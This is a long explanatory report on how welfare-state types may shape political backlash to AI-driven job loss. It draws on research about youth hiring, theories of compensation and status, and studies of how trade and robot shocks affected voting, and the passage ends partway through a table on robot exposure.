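# Political backlash to AI job loss across welfare states: evidence and forecasts

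## What is being forecast: AI job loss, backlash and types of welfare state

Political backlash to AI job loss is the reaction that may follow if artificial intelligence takes over paid work and the people who lose out turn against the technology, its makers or the government. It can take the form of votes, strikes, protests or demands for new laws. Its strength and direction may depend on the welfare state, the public support for people who are out of work, ill or old, which varies widely among rich democracies. For example, a bookkeeper who loses her job in Copenhagen can draw unemployment benefit for two years, while in Miami her benefit may stop after twelve weeks.

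No rich democracy has lost a large share of its jobs to AI in a short time, so every forecast is an extrapolation from something else, such as the factory closures that followed Chinese imports, the spread of industrial robots, or polls about a future that respondents have to imagine. None of these closely matches AI job loss. More than 70 percent of the industrial robots in the standard international count work in car manufacturing, according to *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (Gallego and Kurer 2022), a review of research on technology and voting. Generative AI, software that produces text, images and computer code, mostly affects office work. Gallego and Kurer also stress that computers made more winners than losers, and that these "ordinary winners" tend to support the political status quo. They therefore expect less electoral backlash than many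 people assume. That expectation depends on the relative size of the two groups and the speed of change, and fast AI displacement could alter both.

Displacement means losing a job, or the chance of one, because a machine or a foreign producer now does the work. The definition includes lost chances because most of the displacement economists have found so far consists of jobs that young people never got.

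### Backlash and unease

Backlash means votes, protest or concrete policy demands directed against a change or the people blamed for it. Worry alone doesn't count. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury's economics department, DG Trésor, cites a survey in which 62 percent of French people thought AI puts jobs at risk. A forecaster can infer very little from that about how they will vote. Respondents would be part of a backlash if, for example, they backed a party because it promised a tax on automation, or walked out over a chatbot in their call centre.

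Backlash is harder to identify in practice than to define, because people vote for many reasons. A clerk's vote for the radical right (parties that combine nationalism, strict law and order and hostility to elites) is backlash only if the threat to her job influenced it. Researchers therefore compare people with different exposure, meaning how far imports, robots or AI could replace or change work in a person's occupation, industry or region.

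Workers may also blame trade or immigration for harm caused by technology. Gallego and Kurer give three reasons for this: technological change is complex and hard to see, conflicts between "us" and "them" make a more compelling story, and some politicians gain by telling that story. A country could therefore have a strong backlash to AI job loss even if few people there mention AI.

### Five directions

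Voters who agree that something must be done about lost jobs can want very different policies. Some want compensation, meaning money or services for people who lose from economic change. For example, the United States created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 for workers who lost their jobs to imports. The program paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits, but Congress let it lapse for new applicants in 2022.

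Others would rather keep their jobs than be compensated for losing them. Job-protecting restriction means rules or taxes that limit the use of AI to keep people in work. South Korea's government came close to this in 2017, when it moved to reduce a tax break for firms that invest in automation. Newspapers called the measure the world's first robot tax.

Safety regulation aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems or loss of human control over them, whatever the effect on jobs. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. Safety rules and rules that respond to job loss can both slow AI down, and the same politician may support both. One way to distinguish them is to ask whether a rule would still make sense if AI put nobody out of work. SB 53 would, but a robot tax mostly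 would not. Some rules serve both purposes. In 2025, Illinois barred AI systems from providing therapy, which protects patients from bad advice and therapists from a cheap competitor.

Protectionism raises barriers against foreign goods, services, workers or technology providers. A familiar example is the tariffs the United States placed on Chinese goods from 2018. With AI, the target could be a foreign software company, since most countries buy their strongest models from abroad.

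The fifth direction, acceleration, is public policy that speeds up the building and use of AI through subsidy, infrastructure or lighter rules. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres. The forecast includes acceleration, although it isn't strictly backlash, because a government under pressure over jobs may well choose it, arguing that the new jobs will go to whichever country builds the technology first.

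### Three welfare regimes, and two more

The usual way to sort welfare states comes from the Danish sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen's *The Three Worlds of Welfare Capitalism* (1990). He argued that total spending is a poor guide, because two countries can spend the same amount in quite different ways. He asked instead how far people can keep up a decent living without selling their labour. He called this decommodification, because labour is less like a commodity when workers don't have to accept whatever the market offers.

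Esping-Andersen scored how generous pensions, sickness benefit and unemployment insurance were in 18 countries around 1980. A programme scored higher if it replaced more of an ordinary worker's pay, required a shorter record of contributions, had a shorter wait for the first payment and paid benefits for longer. He then weighted each score by the share of people the programme covered. The United States scored 13.8, West Germany 27.7 and Sweden 39.1.

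From this and other features he identified three welfare regimes, each a characteristic mix of state benefits, labour rules and family or market provision. In the liberal regime (the United States, the United Kingdom), the state offers modest benefits, many of them only to the poor, and expects everyone else to buy private insurance or get it through an employer. The conservative regime (Germany, France, Austria) ties benefits to past contributions, so well-paid workers keep something like their former standing, and it relies on families for care. In the social democratic regime (Denmark, Sweden), taxes pay for generous benefits and services that reach nearly everyone, which is expensive and works only if most adults have jobs.

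Later scholars found that some countries fitted none of the three types. In 1996 Maurizio Ferrera described a southern European type in Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece, with good pensions and strong protection for people in secure jobs but little support for everyone else, who relied on their families. In 2000 Ian Holliday proposed an East Asian type, which he called productivist because governments in places such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan had subordinated social policy to economic growth. Companies and relatives there provided much of the support that European states paid for.

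Many political scientists expect backlash to be weaker where the state compensates workers more for losing their jobs, a claim known as the compensation hypothesis.

### One dismissed office worker in three countries

A hypothetical payroll clerk is 35, single and without children. She has worked at the same firm for ten years and earns roughly her country's average wage. Her employer buys an AI system that does most of the payroll and lays her off.

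In the United States, an employer can usually dismiss a clerk the same day without giving a reason. Federal law requires larger firms to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but this doesn't cover the dismissal of a single clerk. She also loses her employer's health insurance unless she pays the whole premium.

In Germany, the employer must show that the job no longer exists. If several clerks do similar work, the firm must weigh seniority, age, dependants and disability when choosing whom to dismiss. A clerk with ten years' service is entitled to four months' notice. Laws that make it slow or costly to dismiss workers are called employment protection.

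Denmark is known for making dismissal easy, which is true for many manual workers. Salaried staff, however, are covered by a separate law that gives our clerk six months' notice. Her benefit then depends on whether she has joined an unemployment insurance fund, which is voluntary. If she has not, she can only apply for means-tested cash assistance, which people with savings or a working spouse often cannot get.

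The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, compares such cases using the net replacement rate, which is a household's income out of work, after taxes and benefits, as a percentage of its income in work. The OECD's model applies each country's rules to a hypothetical worker. A rough calculation of the same kind, using 2025 benefit rules, gives these figures for the clerk.

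| | Notice | Benefit as share of former take-home pay | Longest duration | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | none | about a quarter | 12 weeks when unemployment is low | food stamps |
| California | none | a little over two-fifths | 26 weeks | food stamps, public health insurance |
| Germany | 4 months | 60% | 12 months | means-tested basic support plus rent |
| Denmark (fund member) | 6 months | about 55%, slightly more in the first three months | 24 months | means-tested cash assistance |

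The Danish clerk gets a slightly smaller share of her pay than the German one because Danish funds replace 90 percent of earlier earnings only up to a cap of about 21,000 kroner a month, which workers reach well below the average wage. A Danish shop assistant on two-thirds of average pay would keep closer to four-fifths of her income. For office workers, the group most exposed to generative AI, the Danish system is generous mainly because support lasts longer. Counting notice, the Danish clerk has two and a half years before she moves to means-tested support, compared with sixteen months in Germany and three to six months in the two American states.

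Welfare states also differ in how much they help people find work. Passive labour market policy replaces lost income, while active policy helps people into new work through training, job search or wage subsidies. Denmark has long spent a larger share of its national income on active policy than almost any other OECD country. An unemployed clerk there has to take part in these programmes to keep her benefit.

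### Where the types fit badly

The regimes are rough categories, and some of the differences within them matter for AI job loss. Britain and the United States, the two standard liberal cases, are not much alike. In 2025 Britain paid our clerk's equivalent a flat £92 a week for six months, around 15 percent of average take-home pay and less than Florida offers. Yet she would keep her health care, because the National Health Service covers everyone, and she could claim means-tested help with rent. Britain scored 23.4 on Esping-Andersen's own index, closer to West Germany than to the United States.

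The duration of unemployment insurance doesn't follow the types neatly either. A French worker under 55 can receive it for up to 18 months, compared with 12 in Germany, and a Spanish worker with a long career can receive it for two years, the same maximum as in Denmark. When Lyle Scruggs and James Allan recomputed the index in 2006, several countries changed rank and the case for three distinct clusters looked weaker.

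A deeper problem with the index is that it was built around a worker with a steady job and a record of contributions. In the 1990s, feminist scholars such as Ann Orloff objected that this left out people, mostly women, who had never had such a job. The same objection applies to young people whom AI keeps out of their first job. Forecasts can start from the regime label, but how much benefits pay, how long they last, who qualifies and how well workers are protected against dismissal probably matter more.

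### Displacement by late 2026

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at a fixed set of firms up to June 2026. It found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4 percent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

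Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a 15 percent shortfall a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap, and there has been little effect on base pay. The losses came mainly from firms hiring fewer beginners, with little sign of extra dismissals, and are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task outright. Employment is flat or rising where people use it to assist their own work.

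Researchers dispute how much of this AI caused. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) called the diagnosis flawed when the Stanford team's headline figure was still 16 percent. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, used 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to argue that blaming AI is premature, because the jobs most exposed to it are also those that shifted to remote work after the pandemic. Firms may have stopped hiring beginners because they could no longer train them in person.

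Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the gap survives controls for remote work and interest rates, and that it kept widening long after rates had peaked. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they also concede that the gap shrinks once they account for education, that part of the divergence began before generative AI, and that national surveys give smaller numbers than ADP's records. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, also finds a decline in government data, with employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed combinations of industry and state falling 12 percent over ten quarters, again mainly through fewer hires. AI has probably caused some of the decline, but 19 percent looks too high as an estimate of its contribution.

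France looks similar despite its much stricter dismissal law. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, the central bank, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer people were leaving jobs as well, and firms that used AI intensively had no fewer staff overall than other firms, so people with jobs are keeping them while newcomers struggle to get in. Since the same thing is happening in the United States, where firms can dismiss workers almost at will, employment protection can't be the whole explanation. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported from the French figures that jobs people can do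 from home are also easier to automate, which is the overlap that troubles Lambert and Schindler.

Youth hiring has also declined in Canada, but a new Statistics Canada study does not attribute much of the decline to AI, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. An earlier paper in the agency's journal, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew up to December 2025 regardless of exposure to AI. However, the Bank of Canada observed that unemployed workers in highly exposed occupations were taking longer to find a new job, although people in those occupations lost or left jobs at about the same rate as people in other occupations.

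Genre and Parpais report, from a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, that two-thirds of French firms with 20 or more employees were using generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions. Firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Expert forecasts of job loss range from almost none to a great deal.

The people affected so far are mostly young graduates who cannot find a first job, and unemployment insurance was not designed for them. Germany normally requires twelve months of contributions within the last two and a half years, and American states require recent earnings. Denmark is unusual in paying new graduates who join an insurance fund promptly, though at a lower rate and for only one year. German and American graduates are therefore in much the same position, relying on their parents, casual work or means-tested help. The large difference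 between the two countries' welfare states will matter for those affected by AI only once it starts to take jobs from people who already have them.

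## Theories of how welfare states shape the political response

If AI starts to take people's existing jobs, a generous welfare state may soften the reaction, depending largely on what people resent about losing work. Some scholars think they mainly resent losing income, which benefits can replace, while others think they mainly resent losing social standing, which benefits can't restore. Two other theories concern what existing programmes have led voters to expect and which workers have protected jobs to defend.

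### Compensation

Scholars developed the compensation hypothesis to explain the politics of trade. It holds that opening a country's markets raises its total income but exposes some workers to sudden losses. Those workers want insurance against unemployment, which private companies rarely sell, so elected governments provide it out of taxes. Workers who can count on this support then tolerate open markets instead of voting to close them. Applied to AI, the argument implies that such workers would also tolerate software that threatens their jobs instead of voting to restrict it.

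The idea owes much to Karl Polanyi, who argued in *The Great Transformation* (1944) that nineteenth-century governments tried to free markets from social control and that societies then fought back. He called this the double movement. As John Ruggie recounts in *International regimes, transactions, and change* (1982), Polanyi saw the same reaction in the American New Deal, the Soviet five-year plans and the Nazi economy. Polanyi's theory therefore gives reason to expect a reaction to unprotected job loss, but little basis for predicting its direction.

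After the Second World War, governments agreed to open trade together while each kept the freedom to shield its own people from economic shocks, a compromise Ruggie called embedded liberalism. For example, the International Monetary Fund could not oppose a devaluation on the grounds that a country's social policies had made it necessary.

David Cameron later made the statistical case in *The Expansion of the Public Economy* (1978), which compared five explanations for the growth of government in 18 rich countries and found that openness to trade predicted it best. Cameron (2006) recalled that party politics alone could not fully explain the growth, because public revenue had also grown fast in the Netherlands, Belgium and Ireland, where the left seldom governed. Peter Katzenstein's *Small States in World Markets* (1985) explained how small countries that depended on exports coped with open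 trade. They could not resort to tariffs, so governments, unions and employers bargained over who should bear the costs of economic change.

Rodrik (1998), in *Why do More Open Economies Have Bigger Governments?*, extended the link between trade openness and larger government to poorer countries and found it strongest where export and import prices were most volatile. *On the Relationship between Trade Openness and Government Size* (2019) limited the link to democracies with volatile export prices.

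This evidence supports the second and third steps, that exposed countries build bigger governments. A forecast about AI depends on the fourth step, that insured voters keep supporting open markets, which this evidence doesn't establish.

The second step is also open to doubt. Barth, Finseraas and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Rise of China Lead to the Fall of European Welfare States?*, write a voter's interest in the welfare state as

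u(w(1 − bg)) + h × u(g)

Here u is the satisfaction a person gets from income, w is her earnings, g is the generosity of benefits, b is the tax needed for each unit of generosity, and h is her vulnerability to economic shocks. Generous benefits become more attractive as h rises but less attractive as w falls, because the same tax rate hurts more when she has less to live on. Import competition both raises h and lowers w. In more than 150 European regions exposed to Chinese imports, the fall in income outweighed the rise in risk, and support for pro-welfare parties declined. If AI has the same effect, demand for better unemployment insurance may be greatest while workers fear for their jobs, and fade once their pay has fallen.

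Support for the welfare state also depends on who faces economic risk. Washington Monthly's *What Explains Support for the Welfare State* (2012) describes work by Philipp Rehm and co-authors on how income and risk together shape that support. Better-off voters have little reason to pay for insurance where the poor bear most of the risk, so support is broader where some well-paid people also feel insecure. AI that threatened the jobs of accountants and programmers could therefore broaden support for unemployment insurance, even in the United States.

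The hypothesis implies that backlash will be strongest in liberal regimes, weaker in conservative ones and weakest in social democratic ones. *The Next Great Transformation*, an Ideas Letter essay applying Polanyi to AI, similarly forecasts an illiberal reaction in the United States and more stability in Europe. But its forecast for Europe relies partly on total social spending, 19.2 percent of the EU's national income in 2023, the kind of measure Esping-Andersen distrusted. Germany and Denmark replace similar shares of our payroll clerk's pay in the first year, so on this theory reactions in the two countries should differ little until German insurance runs out.

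### Status

Gidron and Hall (2017) argue in *The Politics of Social Status* that a job provides subjective social status, the respect people believe they receive from the rest of society, as well as income. They also argue that people who feel their status slipping become more hostile to outsiders. By this argument, a payroll clerk who loses her job can lose status even if benefits replace 80 percent of her pay. Radical right parties appeal to people who feel this loss by attacking immigrants and elites and by offering national greatness as another source of pride. The appeal should be greatest among people a few rungs above the bottom of the social ladder, who still have some status to defend.

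Gidron and Hall used a 2009 survey in 15 countries that asked people to place themselves on a ten-step social ladder. With income, education and occupation held constant, the predicted chance of voting for the populist right was about 6 percent for people of medium-high status and 11 percent for people of medium-low status. The extra support among people a few rungs from the bottom was smaller than they had expected, and they warn that such correlations cannot establish cause.

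Thomas Kurer, in *The Declining Middle* (2020), applied the theory to technology. He followed people in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, in Germany, Switzerland and Britain. He argued that losing a job prompts economic demands, while keeping one in a shrinking occupation makes people worry about their place in society. His results linked support for the populist right to this sense of relative decline rather than to unemployment or hardship. He concluded that traditional welfare policy might be an ineffective remedy.

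That would make the current pattern of AI displacement politically awkward. Firms have mostly cut hiring and kept their staff, so many people in exposed occupations are in the position Kurer describes. They have lost nothing that unemployment insurance covers, but their status can fall even if their pay rises, because status is relative. In *Who Is Left Behind?*, Ciccolini therefore measures people's place in the income ranking separately from changes in their finances, and identifies loss of place as the economic source of radical right support in 23 elections across 11 European countries.

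Young people shut out of a profession haven't lost a job, but they may have expected to get one. *Disappointed Expectations* (Kurer and van Staalduinen 2022) defines "status discordance" as the gap between the status people expected as children and the status they reached as adults. A law graduate who works in a warehouse because AI reviews contracts would have a large gap, even if her income were adequate.

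Tarik Abou-Chadi's *Threats to social status and support for far-right political parties* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2025) reports that the predicted chance of voting for the radical right rises from 6 percent for people at low risk of unemployment to 15 percent for those at high risk. Having a partner at risk also raises it. He interprets this as fear of losing status, but households at risk of unemployment also fear losing income, so the result fits the compensation hypothesis too. His conclusion allows for both explanations, since he thinks cuts to services and benefits have fed grievances that the far right exploits.

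The status theory implies that backlash will differ much less between regimes than benefits do. Backlash may even be strongest in conservative regimes, because their benefits preserve the rank that people's occupations gave them. Silja Häusermann, in *The Future of Work*, notes that skilled male factory workers are paid better than low-skilled service workers and have income cover if they lose their jobs, yet feel worst off. She doubts that even a generous minimum income would change how they feel.

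### A worked illustration

A simple formula puts the two theories together:

grievance = risk of loss × wage × (1 − replacement rate) + status loss

Suppose a worker earns 100 and has a 10 percent risk of losing her job. If benefits replace 40 percent of her pay, the income part of her grievance is 0.1 × 100 × 0.6 = 6. If they replace 80 percent, it is 2. Adding a status loss of 5, which benefits don't reduce, brings the total to 11 in the first case and 7 in the second. The units are arbitrary, and nobody has measured status loss on such a scale.

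| | Replacement rate 0.4 | Replacement rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Income only, risk 0.1 | 6 | 2 |
| With a status loss of 5 | 11 | 7 |
| With a status loss of 5 and risk of 0.3 | 23 | 11 |

The more generous system removes two-thirds of the grievance if only income counts, but little more than a third if status counts too. Replacing all the worker's pay would still leave a grievance of 5. To eliminate it with cash alone, the government would have to promise her 150 percent of her old wage.

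In the last row, by contrast, the risk of job loss triples and the generous system's advantage grows from 4 to 12. Cash compensation may therefore do little to reduce backlash when an occupation declines slowly but a good deal during a wave of dismissals, provided status loss doesn't grow just as fast.

The formula also assumes that everyone in the occupation feels the status loss, including the nine in ten who keep their jobs. If only dismissed workers felt it, the average status loss would be 0.5, and the totals would be 6.5 and 2.5, close to the result for income alone. Kurer's work suggests that many who keep their jobs do feel it.

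With the replacement rates estimated earlier for a clerk on an average wage, the income part is about 7.5 in Florida, 4.5 in Denmark and 4 in Germany. A new graduate with no right to benefits would score 10 anywhere. Denmark's main advantage is how long its benefits last, which the formula ignores.

### Feedback from existing programmes

Welfare programmes also change what voters want, whereas both theories so far treat the welfare state as given. In *The New Politics of the Welfare State* (1996), the political scientist Paul Pierson argued that cutting a welfare state is quite different from building one. Expansion gave people popular benefits, but cuts take money from pensioners or the unemployed, who notice at once, while each taxpayer gains a little and may not notice. Programmes also create groups that organise to defend them. In an earlier book, quoted in a review by the Independent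 Institute, Pierson wrote that voters react more strongly to losses than to equal gains.

On this theory, anger depends more on changes in support than on its level. Suppose a government cuts the replacement rate in the illustration from 0.8 to 0.6. The income part of the grievance rises from 2 to 4, still below the 6 in a country that has always paid 0.4. The formula gives the second country a higher grievance score, but Pierson's argument suggests there would be more protest in the first. AI could force such cuts if it displaced many workers, because they would claim benefits and stop paying payroll taxes, and the most generous systems would owe the most in benefits.

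Welfare programmes also affect how taxpayers see recipients. Esping-Andersen argued in his 1990 book that the risk of revolt against the welfare state depends less on how much it spends than on whether the middle class benefits. In 1998, Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme described a "paradox of redistribution", in which countries that aim benefits only at the poor tend to redistribute less because most voters get nothing from the programmes and won't pay much for them. Taxpayers are also more likely to ask whether recipients deserve help when officials must decide who is needy.

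Such resentment is separate from backlash against AI, but it can make people who react against AI less likely to support compensation. A displaced American clerk might want limits on AI but vote against higher benefits because she thinks they go to people who don't work. She might judge other displaced clerks more kindly, since losing a job to software is hard to blame on laziness.

In social democratic regimes, voters should stay fairly calm while benefits hold and react sharply if a government cuts them. In conservative regimes, the expected response is a fierce defence of benefits that workers have paid for and suspicion of people who haven't contributed. In liberal regimes, fewer middle-class voters defend unemployment benefits, so resentment of recipients should be strongest there.

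### Insiders and skills

Torben Iversen and David Soskice proposed in 2001 that people's views on social protection depend on whether they could use their skills elsewhere. Suppose two workers each earn 100, but 60 of the first worker's pay comes from skills useful only in her industry, compared with 10 of the second's. If both lose their jobs and have to change industry, the first can earn 40 and the second 90, so the first has much more reason to want secure employment and generous benefits. Protection in turn makes it safer to learn a narrow trade, which is one reason apprenticeships thrive in Germany.

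David Rueda argued in 2005 that workers are divided by how secure their jobs are. Insiders have permanent, protected jobs, while outsiders are unemployed, on temporary contracts or still looking for a first job. Insiders want strict dismissal law but have less use for active labour market policy, which raises their taxes and trains people who may compete with them. In Rueda's account, social democratic parties tend to side with insiders because they are the parties' core voters.

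Dismissal protection need not make workers hostile to new technology. Gingrich and Wu (2024), in *Comparative political economy of technology adoption*, describe the political scientist Suzanne Berger's visit to a German factory where one worker with a robot could do what had taken two. The company moved the others to new tasks, and the staff told Berger that the work had become less tiring. When firms can't easily dismiss people, they have a reason to buy machines that make skilled workers more productive, although they may also hire fewer newcomers.

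Gingrich and Wu found only weak support for this theory in survey data. Workers in similar jobs worried roughly equally about technology across countries, and national differences were larger among people who felt less at risk. The recent fall in youth hiring in France fits the theory, but the similar fall in the United States doesn't.

AI may also undermine the theory's account of skills. Iversen and Soskice treated general skills as a source of security, since a person who writes well or handles figures can move to another industry. Generative AI does these tasks in every industry at once, so American office workers might want much more protection than the theory predicts.

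The theory implies that demand for restrictions to protect jobs should be strongest in conservative regimes, where organised insiders have the most to defend and young outsiders would bear much of the harm. Liberal regimes should see less organised resistance, because fewer workers have secure jobs. In Denmark, unions should care more about benefits and retraining than about keeping particular jobs. The prediction is less clear for Sweden, which has the same regime type as Denmark but stricter dismissal law.

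### What voters want and what parties offer

None of these theories fully explains why an angry clerk votes for one party rather than another. *Why Does Globalization Fuel Populism?* (Rodrik, 2020) separates what voters want (the demand side of politics) from what parties offer (the supply side). It describes four routes from an economic shock to a populist vote, each with a counterpart for AI.

- The clerk loses her job and votes for a candidate who promises to restrict AI.
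- Insecurity makes her draw a sharper line between "us" and "them", and she votes against immigration.
- Her views stay the same, but parties move towards more extreme positions on technology or trade, so her choice is different.
- A party that is losing the argument about jobs deliberately campaigns on national identity instead, and she votes on that.

The first two routes are on the demand side and the last two on the supply side. The second and fourth would look like cultural voting in a survey, even though both start with job loss. Rodrik found much evidence for the demand-side routes after trade shocks, but virtually no systematic research on the fourth.

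Parties may find AI easier to campaign on than earlier automation because a handful of well-known companies sell the leading AI models, whereas factory robots are not associated with famous companies. Since most of these AI companies are American, the same grievance could produce protectionism in France and a fight over regulation in the United States.

Rodrik also distinguishes why many people vote for populists from why their number has risen. Culture changes slowly, he argues, so it is unlikely to explain a sudden rise. Welfare regimes also change slowly, so while they may affect how strongly a country reacts to AI, the timing of the reaction probably depends on job losses, benefit cuts and the choices of parties.

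| Theory | Liberal regimes | Conservative regimes | Social democratic regimes | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Strongest backlash | Moderate backlash | Weakest backlash while benefits last | Equally exposed workers react alike whatever their benefits |
| Status | Strong radical right vote | Strong, perhaps strongest | Nearly as strong, despite high benefits | Better benefits sharply reduce the radical right vote among exposed workers who still have jobs |
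| Feedback | Resentment of benefit recipients, little defence of benefits | Fierce defence of earned benefits | Calm until cuts, then sharp protest | Cuts cause no more anger than benefits that were always low |
| Insiders and skills | Little organised resistance | Strongest demand for job-protecting restriction | Demand for retraining and benefits, clearest in Denmark | Protected workers want limits on AI no more than others do |

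## Elections after import competition, robots and factory decline

Decades of factory job loss offer the best test of these theories, because people cast real votes while it was happening. As Chinese goods and industrial robots spread, the regions and workers most exposed to them moved towards the radical right in Western Europe and, eventually, towards the Republicans in the United States. The European shift was usually between 0.5 and 3.5 percentage points, when radical right parties averaged about 5 percent of the vote. Scholars disagree about how much of those parties' growth this explains.

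### The shift-share method

A researcher can't simply compare towns that lost factories with towns that kept them. Bad local government might drive out employers and also turn voters against the mainstream parties, and the comparison would then blame the lost jobs for both. Economists instead estimate how hard a region was likely to be hit, given what it produced before the shock began:

exposure of a region = sum over industries of (industry's old share of the region's jobs × national import growth per worker in that industry)

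A shift-share measure combines national shifts with past local job shares. For robots, it uses growth in robots per worker instead of imports.

Suppose a country has two regions, each with 30 percent of its jobs in factories. Region A mostly makes textiles and region B mostly makes machinery. Over two years, imports from China grow by €300 for every textile worker in the country and by €50 for every machinery worker.

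| | Textile jobs | Machinery jobs | Exposure | Exposure predicted from US imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 25% | 5% | €77.50 | €66 |
| Region B | 5% | 25% | €27.50 | €30 |

Region A's exposure is 0.25 × 300 + 0.05 × 50 = €77.50 per worker, €50 more than region B's, although both regions have the same share of factory jobs. The job shares must date from before the shock, because otherwise a region that had already lost its textile mills would seem to have low exposure.

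Using actual import growth can lead researchers to underestimate the harm trade does. In a boom, people buy more of everything, including Chinese goods, and contented voters tend to stay with mainstream parties, so rising imports would coincide with a weak radical right vote. To avoid this, researchers use an instrument, a second variable that is linked to imports but has no other connection to the vote. The usual choice is the growth of Chinese imports in other rich countries, which mostly reflects changes inside China. In the last column, US imports from China have grown by the equivalent of €250 per textile worker and €70 per machinery worker. The researchers then use only the part of each region's real exposure that these figures predict.

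The result is a causal effect only under certain conditions. *The decline of manufacturing employment and the rise of the far-right* (Bekhtiar, 2025), a study of Austria, describes two, either of which is enough. The first is that a region's old job mix affects votes only through the shock. Bekhtiar considers this implausible, since local industry also shapes who lives in a place and what they believe. He relies on the second, that growth rates in foreign industries are unrelated to local politics. This is easier to accept, but much of the Chinese import shock fell on a few industries, such as textiles, leather, toys and electronics. If textile regions were already moving to the right for another reason, researchers could mistake that trend for an effect of trade.

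Even with an instrument, the method only measures differences between regions within the same country and election. If the radical right gains 4.7 points in region A and 4 points in region B, researchers attribute the 0.7-point difference to A's greater exposure. They can't tell whether the 4 points common to both came from nationwide anger about imports, from immigration or from a popular new party leader. Regional results also don't show whether the people who changed their vote were the ones who lost their jobs.

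### Chinese imports in Western Europe

Colantone and Stanig (2017), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, applied the method to 76 parliamentary elections in 15 Western European countries between 1988 and 2007. They divided the countries into 198 regions and used US imports from China as the instrument. China's share of these countries' manufactured imports rose from about 1 percent to about 7 percent over the period.

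They compared a region more exposed than three-quarters of the others with one more exposed than only a quarter. The gap was €50 of extra imports per worker over two years, the same as between regions A and B. This difference raised the radical right's vote share by about 0.7 percentage points, when its average share was 5 percent. Without the instrument, the estimate is less than a third as large, which they attribute to economic booms of the kind described above.

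Exposed regions also gave more votes to parties with nationalist manifestos. The average party position was more nationalist in Lombardy, a manufacturing region in northern Italy, than in Calabria in the south, and the import shock accounted for about a quarter of the difference.

Colantone and Stanig explain the pattern as a failure of the compensation hypothesis. As companies become freer to move to low-tax countries, governments find it harder to pay for the losses that trade causes. Voters who no longer expect compensation turn to parties that promise protection from foreign goods, even when those parties want lower taxes and a smaller welfare state. Colantone and Stanig call this mixture economic nationalism. The election results they study can't show whether voters reasoned this way, or whether better benefits would have kept them voting for mainstream parties.

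Survey answers from about 60,000 people showed a much smaller effect in the same direction. The €50 gap raised a respondent's chance of having voted for the radical right by about 0.2 percentage points. The effect was about as large for pensioners, service workers and public employees as for other people in the same region, although Chinese factories did not compete with them directly. This suggests that people were reacting to the decline of their area as well as to threats to their own jobs.

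### Chinese imports in the United States

David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi applied the same approach to American politics in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020). They measured the growth of Chinese imports in each local labour market, used Chinese exports to other rich countries as an instrument for that growth, and followed congressional and presidential elections from 2000 to 2016.

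In US congressional elections, the effect of import competition depended on a county's racial makeup. Exposed counties with a white majority became more likely to elect a conservative Republican, while those where white residents were a minority became more likely to elect a liberal Democrat. Moderate Democrats lost ground in both. Campaign donations in exposed places shifted towards both ideological extremes, and Fox News gained a larger share of the television audience. In presidential elections, exposed counties moved towards the Republicans. "Importing Political Polarization?", the paper reporting these results, describes its evidence of an ideological realignment as "strong though not definitive".

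David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi calculated that if Chinese imports had grown half as fast, the Democrats would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania in 2016, and with them the presidency. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen estimated that Hillary Clinton would also have won these states if exposure to robots had stopped growing in the years before the election. Donald Trump won the three states by fewer than 80,000 votes out of about 14 million, so several causes could each have decided the election while moving few votes.

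Before 2012, discontent among American voters hurt by trade helped the Democrats in presidential elections, and Republicans benefited only later. In Italy, radical right parties attracted people hurt by trade until the Five Star Movement, a populist party that was hard to place on the left or right, appeared and took many of their votes. Economic shocks seem to loosen people's attachment to their old party, and Rodrik's account of party supply suggests that their next choice depends partly on who is competing for their votes.

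### Robots in Western Europe

Earlier machines are a more direct guide to AI than trade is. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 Western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They measured each person's exposure to robots, because robots create winners and losers within the same region.

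A person's current job is a poor guide to that exposure. A man who lost his job in a car plant and now cleans a restaurant would look safe from robots, because restaurants use few of them. The researchers therefore estimated what work each person would probably have done before the robots came. They used labour force surveys from the early 1990s to predict the chance that someone of a given age, sex, education and region would work in each occupation. They multiplied each chance by a score for how easily machines could do the job, added up the results, and multiplied the total by the growth of robots in the country.

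Take two invented voters in a country where the number of robots grew by 20 percent over two years.

| | Assembler (score 0.8) | Shop assistant (score 0.5) | Teacher (score 0.1) | Vulnerability | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter with little schooling | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.51 | 0.102 |
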